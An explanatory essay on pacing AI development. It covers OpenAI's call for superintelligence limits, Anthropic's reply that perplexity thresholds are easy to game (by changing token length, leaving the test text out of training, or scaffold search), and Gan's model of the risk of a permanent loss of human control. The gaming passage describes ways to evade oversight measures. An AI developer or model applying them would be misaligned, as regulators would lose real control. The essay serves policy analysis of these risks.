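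A week later, on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would apply to how much smarter AI becomes than people (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and people's abilities improve. Altman and Brockman worry that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

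Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in the post that disclosed how little compute many Claude models had needed. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

A developer could game a test based on perplexity in at least two ways. The first is to change the tokens, which can be whole words or a few letters, because their length affects the score. If a model had a perplexity of 8 with tokens averaging four characters, switching to two-character tokens would lower its perplexity to about 2.8, even if it predicted text equally well. Measuring perplexity per character would solve that problem, but a developer could still make the model better at programming while leaving the kind of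 text used in the test out of its training data.

The larger problem is that perplexity would miss a lot of progress. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A better scaffold can greatly improve an agent without changing the model's perplexity, so automated search over scaffolds could continue at full speed under a perplexity limit. Alongside tests of complete agents, perplexity could still help show when a company has trained a much stronger underlying model.

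### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for delay

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both that AI will stay below a certain level of danger and that development won't fall too far behind. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

The model covers a takeoff that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and the company uses half of it for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. With the same compute, capabilities research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start because better models do the research.

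The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. Its chance per month, called the hazard, has two sources. State hazard comes from using a powerful model and adds up for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this chance at 75% at full speed, following a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

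In this model, slowing down without doing more safety research increases the total hazard, because the step hazard stays the same while the company spends more months exposed to state hazard. Delay helps when it gives safety researchers time to learn things that make every later model safer.

The ceiling on hazard is close to 1% a month. Without any protection, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all of the company's compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months under Gan's central assumption, or about 17 months in total. The deadline lets every milestone arrive up to 12 months late, which leaves 30 months for the whole takeoff. The company therefore cannot meet both the hazard ceiling and the deadline unless safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity,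 the halvings alone would take about 34 months.

Gan's main result is a strategy that works at close to that minimum. The company first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken at full speed. Because compute keeps growing, the delayed path takes a smaller share of it. A company that starts a year late has four times as many chips, so research that would have taken half its compute takes an eighth, and most of the rest can go to safety. The productivity this strategy requires of safety research is at most 21% above the minimum for any strategy. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

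In the version that reaches 8%, customers get no service for the first two years and lose 13% of the total value of five years of service. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of safety work at the start is enough, and the five-year loss is 4.1%. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore let a regulator ask for a shorter delay.

The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and someone who starts from a 5% chance of catastrophe would get very different numbers. The model also assumes that safety knowledge from early AI models protects later ones. If that knowledge goes out of date, the strategy needs more productive research. Enforcing a risk ceiling requires assessors who can tell a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe from a 3% one, and no current safety evaluation comes close to that. The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds,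 since a steady 1% a month adds up to a 26% chance over 30 months.

### What pacing costs

Delay postpones benefits as well as dangers. Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, so delaying it could mean that some people die before those cures arrive. Gan reports lost services and catastrophe risk separately and doesn't try to weigh them against each other.

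Rivals are a bigger obstacle for any company that slows down alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan's 12-month deadline comes from that estimate. Companies in the same country are much closer together. By the same arithmetic, a company with a three-month lead would have 21 months instead of 30, and safety research would have to be at least 0.82 times as productive as Gan assumes. This is a good argument for common limits like those OpenAI proposes, since the companies could then share the longer national lead.

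An agreement between countries would need tools for checking that nobody was cheating. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these tools now, and also warn that a country that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage may threaten or attack that rival first. A slowdown that both sides can verify could reduce that fear, but a secret project on either side would increase it.

The power to halt research can be abused. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows every company except one it favours. Fixed public triggers would leave officials less room for favouritism, but companies find fixed measures easier to game. Letting independent experts decide case by case would make gaming harder but leave more room for favouritism. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed trigger for a short pause, with published reasons and a court's approval required for any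 longer pause.

Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare such rules in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.
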